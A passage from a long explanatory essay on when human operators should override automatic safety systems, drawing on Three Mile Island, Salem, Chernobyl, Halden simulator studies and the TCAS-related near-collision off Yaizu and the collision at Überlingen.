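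Kelly thought that Walters had misunderstood him, and took the matter to Dunn, the manager who analysed emergency cooling. Dunn (1978) warned the company's licensing manager in *Operator Interruption of High Pressure Injection* that the same event at full power could quite possibly, perhaps probably, have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel. Dunn wanted operators to stop the injection only if the separate low-pressure injection system had steadily delivered more water than the high-pressure system could for ten minutes, or if the pressure had returned to normal and the water leaving the reactor was no hotter than normal.

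Both are stopping conditions in the sense used for the pressure vessel, and neither allows stopping because of a high pressurizer level alone. Dunn wrote a second memo that month with revised wording, and Kelly believed that the company would send it to its customers, but it had not done so by March 1979. The Kemeny Commission reported that an NRC official and an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, had also pointed out the problem more than a year before the accident, and that the utilities received no warning.

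### Whether the operators made an error

Investigators and operators disagreed about who was to blame. Time's *Human error is to blame* quoted an investigation report's conclusion that the plant's equipment and emergency procedures "were adequate" to prevent serious consequences if people had let them work as planned. The Kemeny Commission agreed that the operators had turned a minor incident into a serious accident, but it found their training deficient and some procedures inadequate, including the one for a loss of coolant.

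Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse, rejects the charge of operator error. In *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, he argues that the root cause was training from a manufacturer that did not understand how its own reactor behaved when steam leaked from the pressurizer. Operators could fail the company's certification exam if they did not control injection as taught. All five licensed operators involved at Davis-Besse agreed with cutting the injection flow, and Derivan counts about a dozen operators at Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island who made the same choice.

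Derivan supervised one of the crews, so he has a stake in this. But the Walters memo supports him, and Walters wrote it sixteen months before Three Mile Island, when nobody there had an accident to explain. The instructors' assurances to Kelly are evidence against Derivan's account. Perhaps they taught the three checks in class, but operators learned a simpler rule from the exam, never to let the system go solid.

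Neither side disputes that leaving the injection on would have prevented the accident. But if Derivan is right, a rule against stopping safety systems has to do more than restrain careless operators. The operators at Three Mile Island were already following a rule to protect the steam cushion, so a rule to leave the injection running would have helped only if their training had made clear that it took priority over protecting the cushion.

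### Why judgement fails when it is most needed

Safety systems act when something has gone wrong, and the same fault may also have corrupted the operator's information. Suppose the pressure vessel's controller has failed because its sensor has stuck at 9 bar, and the operator's display uses the same sensor. When the trip cuts the power, the display still shows 9 bar, so the fault that made the trip necessary also makes it look like a false activation. At Three Mile Island, the falling pressure that made injection necessary also made the water boil, and the boiling made the reactor look full.

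Instruments designed for normal operation may also fail to track conditions during an accident. At Three Mile Island, several went off scale, and the alarm printer fell more than an hour behind. Small, familiar faults had already made some readings less useful. One emergency procedure listed a temperature of 200°F (93°C) in the relief valve's drain pipe as a sign that the valve was open. The shift supervisor remembered readings of just over 200°F from before the accident, when one of the valves was leaking slightly, so a reading above 200°F did not alarm him.

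Operators also have little time or attention to spare. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. Craig Faust, the other operator at the controls, later said he would have liked to throw away the alarm panel. Derivan recalls about 300 of some 800 alarms flashing within five minutes at Davis-Besse. He thinks his crew recovered partly because the event then slowed down, and because his boss took over one panel, which left him free to think about the pressure and the level together.

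The operators at Three Mile Island had more time. According to a chemical-industry safety newsletter published online by IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, the damage did not begin for two hours, and a correct diagnosis at any time before then would have allowed a full recovery. But by then the operators had made up their minds. Frederick had cut the injection within five minutes of the accident starting. If he had left it running, the crew could have misread the leak for much longer without harming the core.

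Leaving the injection on unnecessarily would also have done far less harm than wrongly stopping it. At the Commission's hearing, Commissioner Patrick Haggerty asked Kelly what harm could have come from leaving it on at the two plants. Kelly answered that with a very small leak, or none, the system would fill completely and water would flow out through the relief valves and continue to cool the core. He agreed that this was essentially of no real consequence.

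Other evidence suggests that the fear of a solid system was exaggerated. Derivan had been an instructor at a US Navy training reactor in the 1960s, where the staff deliberately filled the system at power to collect data. "After a week of nervous training the actual event turned into a yawn", he writes. A former nuclear safety manager at Ontario Hydro, a Canadian utility, commented under Derivan's article that reactors at its Pickering station had no pressurizers and always ran solid. Those reactors were designed for it, so they do not prove that Three Mile Island could have run solid without damage. They do show that engineers can manage a solid system, whereas a melted core cannot be returned to service.

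Finally, the people deciding whether to override often have a reason to want the activation to be false. An unneeded trip spoils the vessel's batch at once, and the operator has to explain the loss. Wrongly restoring the heat might cause harm, but on most days it does not. At Three Mile Island, where the reactor had already shut down, the bias came from concern for the equipment and from training that penalised too much water more heavily than too little, rather than from lost production.

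### What a judgement of "false" is worth

A calculation with invented numbers shows how these reasons fit together. Suppose that a safety system acts 1,000 times, 900 times falsely and 100 times in real emergencies. An operator who examines each activation recognises 95 per cent of the false ones (855) and wrongly dismisses 10 per cent of the real emergencies (10).

The operator will judge 855 of the 900 false activations (95 per cent) to be false, along with 10 of the real emergencies. So when the operator judges an activation to be false, that judgement is wrong in 10 of 865 cases, or about 1.2 per cent.

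Whether to act on it depends on the costs. Let C be the cost of letting an unneeded safety action run, and L the extra loss from stopping one that was needed. Stopping all 865 activations saves 855 × C and costs 10 × L. The savings exceed the losses only if

L < 85.5 × C.

So stopping the safety action is worthwhile only if a missed emergency costs less than about 85 times as much as an unneeded activation. If an unneeded trip of the vessel spoils a $2,000 batch, the limit is $171,000. A burst vessel full of hot liquid in a factory could easily cost more than that, even if it hurt nobody. The operator should therefore leave the heat off, even though they are almost certain that the trip was false.

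If the Three Mile Island accident cost $1 billion to $1.86 billion, then by a rough calculation, stopping the injection would have been worth it financially only if an unneeded injection cost more than about $12 million to $22 million, even for an operator as good as the one in the example. The Commission estimated that replacing the reactor's lost electricity cost roughly half a million dollars a day, so an unneeded injection would have had to keep the plant shut for something like 25 to 40 days to justify stopping it.

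Experience can also mislead operators. By the same numbers, an operator who stops every activation that looks false will be right about 85 times for each mistake. After a few dozen successes, stopping will seem safe, and colleagues who leave the system alone will seem too cautious.

### Why 10 per cent was too kind

The example assumes that an operator dismisses only one real emergency in ten. At Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island, every operator involved in the decision went along with cutting back coolant injection that the reactor needed. People in one control room influence each other, so the dozen operators are not a dozen independent tests. But even if each crew counts as a single test, the chance of both being wrong would be only 1 per cent if the true rate were 10 per cent.

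Two cases are a small sample, and they are famous because they went wrong. Kelly remembered a report of about 20 failures of such relief valves, and the behaviour of the crews in the other cases would be better evidence of how often operators make this mistake. But both crews made it because they believed that a full pressurizer meant a full reactor. An operator who believes this will dismiss nearly every real emergency in which boiling raises the pressurizer level.

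| Real emergencies the operator dismisses | Chance of real danger after a judgement of "false" | Stopping pays if a missed emergency costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% | 85 times an unneeded activation |
| 25% | 2.8% | 34 times |
| 50% | 5.5% | 17 times |
| 95% | 10.0% | 9 times |
| 100% | 10.5% | 8.6 times |

At 95 per cent, the operator dismisses real and false activations equally often, so the chance of real danger is still 10 per cent, the same as before the operator's judgement. At 100 per cent, the judgement is slightly worse than useless because the chance of danger is now higher than before, yet the operator may feel as certain as in the first row.

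A 10 per cent rate could still be right as an average over all emergencies, if most of them are easy to recognise. But the average would not help a crew whose injection pumps have just started, because the crew does not yet know which kind of emergency it is in.

A second, independent check greatly improves the odds. If the operator in the original example also consults another equally accurate reading that shares no faults with the first, 812 false activations and 1 real emergency will pass both checks. The chance of real danger falls from 1.2 per cent to about 0.12 per cent, and the break-even ratio rises from about 85 to about 812. At Three Mile Island, the pressure and temperature together would have shown that the water was boiling and that the level could not be trusted, while a second gauge on the pressurizer would have been misleading in the same way as the first.

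Checking takes time, which is a reason to let the safety action run in the meantime. Dunn's conditions followed this approach by relying on pressure, temperature and injection flow. The nuclear industry rewrote its procedures along similar lines after 1979.

The calculation treats a wrong decision to stop as final, but operators can often reverse it. The Davis-Besse crew restarted its injection before the core was damaged, so L was small. Being able to restart helps little if the operators still believe the reading that misled them. At Three Mile Island, the operators could have turned the pumps back up at any time, but more than three hours passed before they did.

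### When a false activation is dangerous

The case for leaving a safety action alone rests mainly on L, the harm from blocking a needed action, being larger than C, the harm from allowing an unneeded one. C is small when an unneeded injection fills a reactor with water or an unneeded trip spoils a batch. But C may be as large as L when a car brakes hard for a bridge overhead, or when a faulty sensor makes an aircraft's automation push the nose down.

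Suppose a false activation does as much harm as a missed emergency, so L equals C. Every row of the table then favours stopping, including the last, in which the operator's judgement is worse than useless. This result points to a problem with the system more than it supports relying on the operator. With nine false activations for every real one, letting the system act does more harm than good unless a missed emergency is more than nine times as harmful as a false activation. If that condition is not met, the designer should reduce the number of false activations, make them less harmful, or have the system warn the operator instead of acting.

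Between 9 and 85 times, with the original figures, the system is worth having and the operator is right to stop it when they judge an activation to be false. Automatic emergency braking may well fall in this range, which would fit the rules that let drivers interrupt it. The range narrows as the operator's judgement gets worse, and disappears at a miss rate of 95 per cent.

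## How nuclear plants write the rule and its exceptions

Operators find it easier to leave a safety system alone if it rarely activates without cause, so reactor designers make it hard for one faulty sensor to trigger a safety action. They also design these actions to run to completion once started, and plant owners write down the few circumstances in which an operator may stop one.

### Two sensors out of three

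Suppose the pressure vessel's trip has one sensor, and at any moment there is a 1 in 100 chance that it would miss a real danger and a 1 in 100 chance that it is reporting one that does not exist. Adding a second sensor improves one figure and worsens the other. If either sensor can cut the heat, the trip hardly ever misses a danger but acts falsely about twice as often. If both must report danger, false activations almost vanish but the trip misses about twice as many dangers. With three sensors, any two of which can cut the heat, both figures improve.

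| Arrangement | Misses a real danger | Acts falsely |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two | 0.01% | 2% |
| Both of two | 2% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Any two of four | 0.0004% | 0.06% |

Many reactor protection systems vote in this way, with three or four separate measuring channels for each quantity. Voting also makes testing easier. With three channels, a technician can set one to report danger, and either of the other two can then start the safety action until the test ends.

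The table assumes that each sensor fails independently. If one fault in twenty struck all the sensors at once, perhaps because one technician miscalibrated them all, those shared faults alone would make the trip miss 0.05 per cent of real dangers. That is more than the separate faults cause in the two-out-of-three arrangement. A fourth sensor of the same kind would prevent almost none of these misses, but a sensor of a different make, or a second trip that responds to temperature instead of pressure, would prevent many more.

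### Starting, finishing and resetting

American rules on completing a safety action rest on two standards from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, IEEE 279 (1971) and its successor IEEE 603 (1991). Both require a safety action, once begun, to continue to completion, whether a sensor or a person started it. In a typical pump circuit, the start signal closes a relay, which then stays closed by drawing current through one of its own contacts. Even if the signal disappears a second later, the pumps keep running until someone deliberately resets the relay.

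In pressurised water reactors built by Westinghouse, the reset for emergency injection has no effect for about the first minute. After that, it returns the pumps to the operators' control but leaves them running, and the operators stop them one at a time. While the reactor stays shut down with its trip breakers open, the reset also prevents the automatic signal from restarting injection, so the crew has to watch for the need and restart the pumps by hand.

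Starting a safety action is much simpler. In Regulatory Guide 1.62, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC, 1973), the NRC's predecessor, asked for an easily reached switch in the control room to start each safety action manually, with the same effect as the automatic signal. The AEC rejected the argument that operators could simply work the switches of the individual pumps and valves, because they may leave out supporting equipment, put a valve in the wrong position or take the steps in the wrong order.

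The manual switch is most useful when the automatic system has failed, so the two should share as little equipment as possible. The NRC's *Manual Initiation of Protective Actions* (2008), a draft revision of the guide, keeps the AEC's preference that they share only the final devices, such as the breakers and pumps. It adds that in a plant with digital protection, the manual controls should connect downstream of the computers, so that a software fault cannot block the switch. The NRC (2010) issued the revised guide that June.

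The draft is much stricter about stopping than starting. Protective devices on the equipment may interrupt the sequence, and an operator may intervene "when directed by procedure", for example after verifying that the activation was false. An operator can therefore start injection with a reason and a switch, but can stop it only when a procedure calls for stopping and the readings satisfy that procedure.

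### Salem, February 1983

The separation between manual and automatic initiation mattered within ten years of the first guide. On 25 February 1983, Unit 1 of the Salem plant in New Jersey was starting up at about 12 per cent of full power when the water in a steam generator fell too low. The protection system signalled a scram. Opening either of two breakers could have cut the power that held the control rods up, but both stayed closed. The crew shut the reactor down by hand within about half a minute.

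Investigators then found that the same thing had happened three days earlier, at about 20 per cent power. An operator had triggered a manual shutdown at almost the same moment that the automatic signal arrived, so nobody had noticed that the automatic shutdown had failed.

Each breaker had two devices that could open it. The undervoltage device released a latch when its current stopped, and the shunt trip pulled the latch when it received current. The automatic signal worked only through the undervoltage device, while the manual switch worked through both. The undervoltage devices had stuck in both breakers, and investigators blamed poor maintenance and lubrication. More voting among sensors could not have helped, because the vote was correct and the fault was in the breakers, which act after the vote.

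The operators succeeded because their switch reached the breakers by a second route, the shunt trip. The NRC later had plants with this type of breaker connect the automatic signal to the shunt trip too. It also had plants review the record of every unplanned shutdown before restarting, which would have exposed the first failure at Salem before the second happened. The half-minute delay was fairly harmless because the reactor was at low power, but at full power the crew would have had much less room for error.

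### When operators may stop emergency injection

The Westinghouse owners' group maintains the emergency guidelines for most of the world's pressurised water reactors. Under these guidelines, the crew may stop emergency injection only when four conditions hold at the same time. The numerical values for these conditions differ from plant to plant.

- The water leaving the core is below its boiling point by a set margin.
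- The steam generators can remove heat, because enough feedwater is flowing to them or at least one holds enough water.
- The reactor's pressure is steady or rising.
- The water level in the pressurizer is above a set minimum.

If the margin or the level later falls too low, the crew must restart the pumps.

How far water is below boiling depends on both its temperature and its pressure. At 580°F (304°C) and 2,200 pounds per square inch (152 bar), the margin is about 70°F. At the same temperature, the margin shrinks to about 25°F at 1,600 pounds and the water boils at about 1,330 pounds, so an operator who watched only a thermometer would have no warning.

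The table applies the four conditions to the Three Mile Island accident at two times: between four and five minutes in, when Edward Frederick cut the injection, and during the quieter period from about 20 minutes to an hour.

| Condition | When Frederick cut the injection | From 20 minutes to an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Margin below boiling | Nearly gone, since the water boiled about a minute later: forbids stopping | None: forbids stopping |
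| Heat removal | Steam generators dry, with no feedwater: forbids stopping | Feedwater restored at 8 minutes: probably allows it |
| Pressure steady or rising | Falling: forbids stopping | Steady at about 1,000 pounds: allows it |
| Pressurizer level | High and rising: allows it | High: allows it |

Three of the four conditions would have forbidden the original cut. By the quieter period, only the margin condition still clearly ruled out low injection, because boiling water can hold a steady pressure for a long time. Without it, the list would have let the crew keep injection low as the reactor slowly emptied. Joseph Kelly's 1977 proposal had no margin condition, but it would have worked at both times because it required a pressure of at least 1,600 pounds, not just a steady one.

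Within days of the accident, in April 1979, the NRC told the owners of Babcock & Wilcox reactors to keep automatic injection running until the low-pressure pumps had taken over and conditions had been stable for 20 minutes. If those conditions were not met, crews had to run injection for at least 20 minutes and until the water was 50°F (28°C) below boiling. The NRC later required plants to install meters that display this margin, so that operators would not have to work it out from a steam table during an emergency.

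The four conditions also allow for false activations. If a faulty signal starts the injection pumps in a healthy reactor, the margin, heat removal and level will usually be satisfactory already, and the crew can soon stop the pumps. They can do this by reading four instruments, without having to decide whether the signal was false, which is the judgement that failed at Three Mile Island.

Some newer control rooms use software to check such conditions. In *Experiments performed in Halden simulators* (Bye, 2020), participants worked with software that sometimes marked a procedure step wrongly. They noticed when it marked a met condition as unmet, but missed cases where it marked an unmet condition as met. For stopping conditions, the missed errors are the dangerous kind, because they could lead a crew to turn off pumps that the reactor needs. The participants were not licensed operators. In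 a follow-up at a nuclear plant's training simulator, the crew checked every step themselves, as their plant had trained them to do.

### Which actions designers may leave to people

Designers can leave a safety action to the crew only if the accident allows enough time. The American Nuclear Society's standard ANS-58.8, *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), gives the minimum response times that designers must assume when they count on an operator in a safety analysis. If the accident allows less time, the designer must automate the action or change the system. *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, a conference paper from General Electric, explains that the times include deliberate margins because designers use them early, before anyone can test a crew. Even with enough time, designers may rely on an operator only where a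 single mistaken manipulation would not take the plant beyond its design limits. The current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), which the society reaffirmed in October 2024, also covers tracking and validating these times.

Regulators often use a simpler figure. The NRC's 2008 draft normally gives operators 30 minutes to analyse and respond to a problem that no automatic system will handle, unless the designer can justify less. German safety standards also use 30 minutes as a general rule. Engineers call this time the grace period. European power companies also consider it when they choose which complicated accidents a new reactor must withstand. Their common requirements, the EUR (2020), list it alongside the accident's likely frequency, the severity of its consequences and how close the plant would be to a sudden worsening.

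The argument for automating is that machines fail less often than people. The NRC's *Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* describes a 1982 assessment, known as item B-17, of whether the agency should require more automation. The assessment assumed that automatic controls fail about once in 10,000 demands, and that trained operators fail about once in 100 during the stressful early part of an accident and once in 1,000 later on. Salem's automatic shutdown failed twice in three days in 1983, so the assumed failure rate for automatic controls may have been too low for poorly maintained equipment.

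The assessment estimated that automating some of the operators' tasks would cost about $72 million and reduce the public's total radiation dose from reactor accidents by 7,800 man-rem, a unit that adds up everyone's individual doses. That was just under 3 per cent of the expected total. The estimate seems too low, because the assessment multiplied the risk from operator error by the share of actions that operators perform, although that risk presumably came from those actions already. Without that step, the reduction is about 38,000 man-rem, nearly five times as large.

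The NRC thought a more detailed analysis could raise or lower the result by a factor of 10 to 100. It closed the item in 2000 without adding requirements because it judged that better training, plant-specific simulators, new emergency procedures and a risk study of every plant had dealt with the problem.

The NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) warned that more plant owners had recently been relying on operators in place of automatic equipment, or shortening the time that operators had to act. Owners often did this without considering whether people could do what was required.

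One example came from Salem's other reactor. After a leak, the emergency pumps first draw water from a large storage tank. Before the tank runs out, the crew must switch the pumps to water collected in the building. At Salem this took more than ten manual actions besides some automatic valve movements. In 1996 the owner changed the sequence and assumed that operators would have 11.3 minutes to complete it after a small leak. In some cases the new sequence interrupted the flow to the core. The NRC found too little evidence that crews could manage the hardest case, in which one valve fails to close by itself. The plant's simulator could not reproduce that failure, so no crew had practised the extra steps under timed conditions.

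At Prairie Island in Minnesota, the owner found that an emergency intake pipe could not supply enough cooling water after an earthquake if the river was low. It planned for operators to shut off less important uses of the water, and assumed they would have time because a canal not built to withstand earthquakes would survive for an hour. The NRC took enforcement action, partly because an operator's mistake could have caused an accident that nobody had analysed.

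The NRC allows some such changes. Its reviewers consider factors such as the route an operator would have to walk, the heat or radiation along the way, the instruments that would show whether the action was needed, and the time it would take to recover from a mistake. They accepted one change that added manual steps to a post-accident sampling system, because mistakes in those steps would have had a negligible effect. But the agency's general position was that "operator action cannot be a substitute for automatic safety limit protection".

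### Procedures that order a block

In one type of accident at a boiling-water reactor, which makes its steam inside the reactor vessel, the emergency procedures call for operators to prevent a safety system from acting.

These reactors have an automatic depressurisation system for leaks that the high-pressure pumps cannot keep up with. If the water level falls very low, the system waits about two minutes and then opens relief valves. This lowers the pressure enough for powerful low-pressure pumps to flood the core, which is the right response when the control rods are in.

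If the rods fail to go in, however, the fuel keeps fissioning, and the crew pumps in boron, which absorbs neutrons, to stop it. Meanwhile, they deliberately lower the water level, because less water circulating through the core means less power. The depressurisation system responds to the low level as it would to a leak. If it activates, the low-pressure pumps pour cold water into a reactor that is still running. Cold water is denser and slows neutrons better, so the power can surge. The water can also wash the boron out of the core.

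The procedures therefore require the crew to block automatic depressurisation early in a failed shutdown. If the reactor later needs depressurising, the operators do it by hand, after preventing the pumps from flooding the core.

The crew decides whether to use the block by checking directly whether the reactor has shut down, not by suspecting that the signal is false. Engineers had worked out beforehand that the system's designers assumed a shut-down reactor. Starting the safety action by hand could also be a mistake here. Operators' general freedom to start safety actions depends on those actions being nearly harmless when they aren't needed, which is true of a scram but not of opening the relief valves on a reactor at power.

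### Departing from the licence in an emergency

No list of exceptions covers every emergency, so American law includes a general one. Under section 50.54(x) of the NRC's regulations, a plant may take reasonable action that departs from its licence or its technical specifications, the legally binding limits on how it may run. It may do so only when the action is immediately necessary to protect public health and safety and no permitted action that would give adequate or equivalent protection is immediately apparent.

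Someone ranked at least as high as a licensed senior operator must approve the departure before it happens, according to the NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification*. The plant must also notify the NRC, normally within an hour.

The rule does not make it easier to justify stopping a safety system on a hunch. At Three Mile Island, leaving the pumps running was an immediately apparent and permitted way to protect the public. The rule fits better where following the licence would leave people in danger, for example if it required the crew to keep using a damaged system when another system, not approved for that purpose, could cool the core.

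### Chernobyl and the disabled protections

The explosion at Chernobyl's fourth reactor on 26 April 1986 became the standard example of operators disabling safety systems. They were testing whether a turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps as it slowed down. Before the test, they disconnected the emergency core cooling system and blocked a signal that would have shut the reactor down when both turbines stopped. In its first report that year, the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the IAEA, relied on the Soviet account and mainly blamed the operators' violations.

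The group revised its view in a second report, INSAG-7, in 1992, after Soviet investigators provided new information. Operating procedures had allowed the crew to block the turbine signal at low power. Disconnecting the emergency cooling was part of the test programme and had no effect on the accident. The first report had also treated running the reactor below 700 megawatts of heat as forbidden, but no rule prohibited it at the time.

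INSAG-7 gave far more weight to the design of the reactor, whose power could rise as its cooling water turned to steam. The control rods also had graphite sections at their lower ends. If most of the rods were fully withdrawn, inserting them initially replaced water at the bottom of the core with graphite, which absorbs fewer neutrons. An emergency shutdown could therefore raise the power there for the first few seconds.

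The operators broke a rule on how many control rods had to stay in the core, but the procedures had presented it mainly as a way to control the distribution of power and had not made clear that the shutdown system depended on it. When the crew pressed the emergency shutdown button, the rods started down and the power surged. If the turbine signal had not been blocked, it would have sent in the same rods about 36 seconds earlier, so it is uncertain whether it would have saved the reactor.

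INSAG-7 still criticised the operators for departing from the test programme and for running the plant for hours without emergency cooling, which it regarded as a sign of a poor safety culture. But the Chernobyl accident is weak evidence that blocking protections destroys reactors. It is stronger evidence that operators need to know what the limits are for, and that being free to start a safety action helps little if the action itself is unsafe.

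### When the procedures do not fit

After Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry wrote much more detailed emergency procedures. They let operators respond to readings, such as the margin below boiling, without first working out what has broken. But the engineers who write the procedures cannot foresee every accident. In 1993, a tube burst in a steam generator at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona. The crew reached the relevant step twice, and both times the radiation monitors that should have revealed the burst were not in alarm, so the procedures led away from the right diagnosis. The crew worked out for themselves what had happened and chose to enter a different procedure, which led back to that diagnosis.

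Massaiu (2016), in *Operators' Autonomous Decisions During Emergencies*, reviewed three studies of how often crews act outside the written procedures, all run on a full-scope simulator at Halden in Norway. In one, based on Palo Verde, 9 of 14 Swedish crews reached the right procedure by a route that the written conditions did not provide. In another, five American crews faced a leak that the procedures could not isolate, and two of them never tried anything beyond the written steps. Crews that followed the procedures more strictly generally did worse, with avoidable releases and smaller safety margins, and they were not consistently faster. The researchers had designed the accidents so that following the procedures exactly would cause trouble, so these results cannot show how strict crews do in ordinary emergencies.

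The third study measured the crews' judgement most directly. In 2013, Massaiu and Holmgren put six crews from one Swedish plant through four difficult scenarios. They counted every adaptation, meaning an intentional action that the current step of the procedure did not direct. This included extra actions and steps taken early, but not mistakes. They judged each adaptation by its effect on the plant's safety. In the preliminary results, about 60 per cent had positive consequences. *Adaptive Automation in Control Rooms* (Fernandes, Bisio and Bye, 2024) gives the share in the final report of 2017 as 67 per cent.

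Better crews succeeded more often when they adapted, though they did not adapt more often than weaker crews. Massaiu attributes the bad decisions to gaps in engineering knowledge and unfamiliarity with how the plant behaves in unusual accidents. Simulator training tends to concentrate on the first hour of an accident, when the procedures are most detailed, but crews have to improvise most after that.

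The sample was small, six crews from one plant, and that plant allowed more flexibility than American plants do. The figure also counts trivial and serious adaptations equally. The actions were not compared with a fixed alternative, so some of the 67 per cent may have helped no more than following the written step would have.

Above all, the 67 per cent covers all departures from procedure, and sending a technician to look for a leak is very different from stopping an injection pump. By the same reasoning as for false activations, if two adaptations in three help and the third does harm, adapting is worthwhile only when the harm is less than about twice the benefit. Adapting is therefore a reasonable bet for an extra inspection but a terrible one for emergency cooling. A plant could sensibly apply both lessons by giving crews more freedom to investigate and anticipate while keeping the stopping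 conditions strict.

Other work from Halden gives reasons for caution about crews' judgement. Andersen, Kozin and Maier (2018), in *Biased Decision Making in Realistic Extra-Procedural Nuclear Control Room Scenarios*, reanalysed the recordings of five crews from three plants, apparently the American ones. They found confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Some crews also made errors because they expected the simulated reactor to behave like their own. Procedures sometimes made these biases worse.

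Following procedures strictly carries a similar risk. *Naturalistic decision making in process control* (Massaiu, 2018) describes crews that start to question a procedure, fail to work out an alternative, and fall back on following it word for word. In 74 decisions by four crews, chosen because they struggled most, nearly every move into a wrong procedure happened in this state, at points where the written guidance was loose.

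After Three Mile Island, American plants added an engineer, the shift technical adviser, to the crew to give an independent view. The Halden study of 2013 also tested this role. According to Bye, the adviser helped in some circumstances but did not improve the crews' general performance, probably because the supervisor gave the adviser tasks and the adviser became another member of the team. Advisers seemed to understand the situation better when they watched the crew on video from another room.

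## Aircraft collision warnings and conflicting instructions

Unlike a reactor crew that stops a safety action in its own plant, a pilot who overrides a collision warning may remove protection from two aircraft. The other crew's escape depends on what this pilot does. The pilot has only seconds to decide, and an air traffic controller may be giving the opposite instruction.

### How the warning system works

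Large airliners carry the Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), a handbook from the body that coordinates air traffic management in Europe, describes it as a last resort for when airspace planning and controllers have failed to keep aircraft apart. TCAS works independently of both.

TCAS sends radio interrogations to nearby aircraft, and their transponders, the devices that answer air traffic control radar, reply. The delay before a reply gives the distance, and the reply contains the altitude. TCAS then divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate the time to closest approach, a method that the American scientist John Morrel proposed in 1956. Two airliners 8 nautical miles (15 km) apart and closing at 960 knots will meet in 30 seconds. An airliner and a light aircraft the same distance apart but closing at 240 knots will meet in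 two minutes. A warning at a fixed distance would come too late in the first case or needlessly early in the second.

Engineers had working prototypes of collision warning systems by the early 1970s, but these would have raised so many unnecessary alarms near busy airports that crews would have stopped trusting them. The US Congress required TCAS on some aircraft after a collision over Cerritos, California, killed 82 people in 1986.

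TCAS gives two kinds of alert. A traffic advisory prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft and get ready. If the danger continues, a resolution advisory (RA) gives them a vertical speed to fly, such as a climb of 1,500 feet per minute. TCAS does not order turns. If both aircraft get an RA, their TCAS units exchange messages so that one RA is to climb and the other is to descend.

In most aircraft, the traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS) cannot move the controls. A reactor's protection system drops the control rods by itself, but a TCAS resolution advisory (RA) does nothing until a pilot follows it, so ignoring an RA has the same effect as overriding it.

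Suppose two aircraft at the same altitude get resolution advisories 36 seconds before they would collide. Aviation standards assume that a pilot reacts within 5 seconds and then changes vertical speed at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity. A pilot who does this and holds a climb or descent of 1,500 feet per minute will have moved about 740 feet vertically by the time the aircraft cross.

| What the pilots do | Vertical distance when the aircraft cross |
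|---|---|
| Both follow their RAs | About 1,470 feet (450 m) |
| One follows, the other stays level | About 740 feet (225 m) |
| One follows, the other moves the same way at the same rate | None |

If one pilot does nothing in response to a collision warning, the aircraft gain only half the intended separation, and if that pilot moves opposite to the instruction, they gain none and stay on a collision course because the other pilot is following theirs.

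### The near-collision off Yaizu

On 31 January 2001, Japan Airlines flight 907, a Boeing 747 with 427 people aboard, was climbing out of Tokyo towards 39,000 feet. The airline's flight 958, a DC-10 with 250 aboard, was cruising at 37,000 feet. According to the final report of Japan's Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission (2002), the trainee controller handling them had forgotten about the DC-10. At 15:54:15 a conflict alert appeared on the radar screen. The trainee confused the two flights and, between 15:54:27 and 15:54:32, told the 747 to descend to 35,000 feet.

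Two seconds later, TCAS issued the DC-10 an RA to descend, and a second after that it issued the 747 an RA to climb. The DC-10's crew followed their RA. The captain of the 747 had already cut the power and begun to lower the nose, and he continued down. Both aircraft started losing height at 15:54:43.

The controllers could not undo the mistake. The trainee twice told the DC-10 to turn, but its crew did not respond. The supervisor then took over the radio and told flight 957 to descend, but no such flight was in the area. At 15:55:02 the supervisor told the 747 to climb and again got no reply. In the 20 seconds before the aircraft passed each other, their recorded altitudes were always within 200 feet.

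In the last few seconds, both crews reacted to what they could see. The DC-10's crew pulled up, against their RA, and the 747's captain pushed the nose down harder. The two aircraft passed at about 15:55:11, and the 747's captain estimated the vertical gap at 10 metres. The sudden dive injured 100 people on the 747, nine of them seriously.

The captain said he ignored the RA because he thought the controller knew the whole traffic situation, had already started down, and feared that pulling up with the engines near idle would stall the aircraft.

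### The collision at Überlingen

Seventeen months later, on the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft were flying at 36,000 feet over southern Germany under the control of the Zurich centre. One was a Boeing 757 cargo jet with two pilots aboard, and the other was a Russian Tupolev Tu-154M taking 60 passengers and nine crew from Moscow to Barcelona. One controller was on duty in Zurich while his colleague rested, a practice management had tolerated for years.

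The times below, in UTC, come from the German accident investigators, in the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

| Time | Boeing 757 | Tupolev Tu-154M |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory |
| 21:34:49 | | The controller begins telling the crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 21:34:56 | RA to descend; the captain starts down about two seconds later | RA to climb; the pilot flying is already pushing the nose down |
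| 21:34:59 | | The copilot points out that TCAS calls for a climb; the instructor replies that the controller is guiding them down |
| 21:35:02 | | The pilot flying pulls back, and the descent stops steepening |
| 21:35:03 | | The controller repeats the instruction, and the instructor acknowledges it |
| 21:35:05 | | The pilot flying pushes forward again; the descent exceeds 2,000 feet per minute |
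| 21:35:10 | RA to descend faster | |
| 21:35:19 | The crew reports a "TCAS descent" to Zurich | |
| 21:35:24 | | RA to climb faster; the copilot points it out again |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. The copilot who twice pointed out the RA was sitting behind the pilots and had no official duties on the flight. The instructor, in the right-hand seat, was the pilot in command.

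Each aircraft had descended about 1,110 feet. If the Tupolev had just stayed level, the Boeing would have passed that far below it. If the Boeing had ignored TCAS and stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed equally far below it, as the controller intended. The crews would probably have avoided the collision if both had followed TCAS or both had followed the controller, but the Boeing crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev crew followed the controller.

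The controller did not know this. TCAS units coordinate with each other, and the controller normally learns of an RA when a pilot reports it. The Boeing's crew did so 23 seconds after their first RA and 13 seconds before the collision.

### What the rules required at the time

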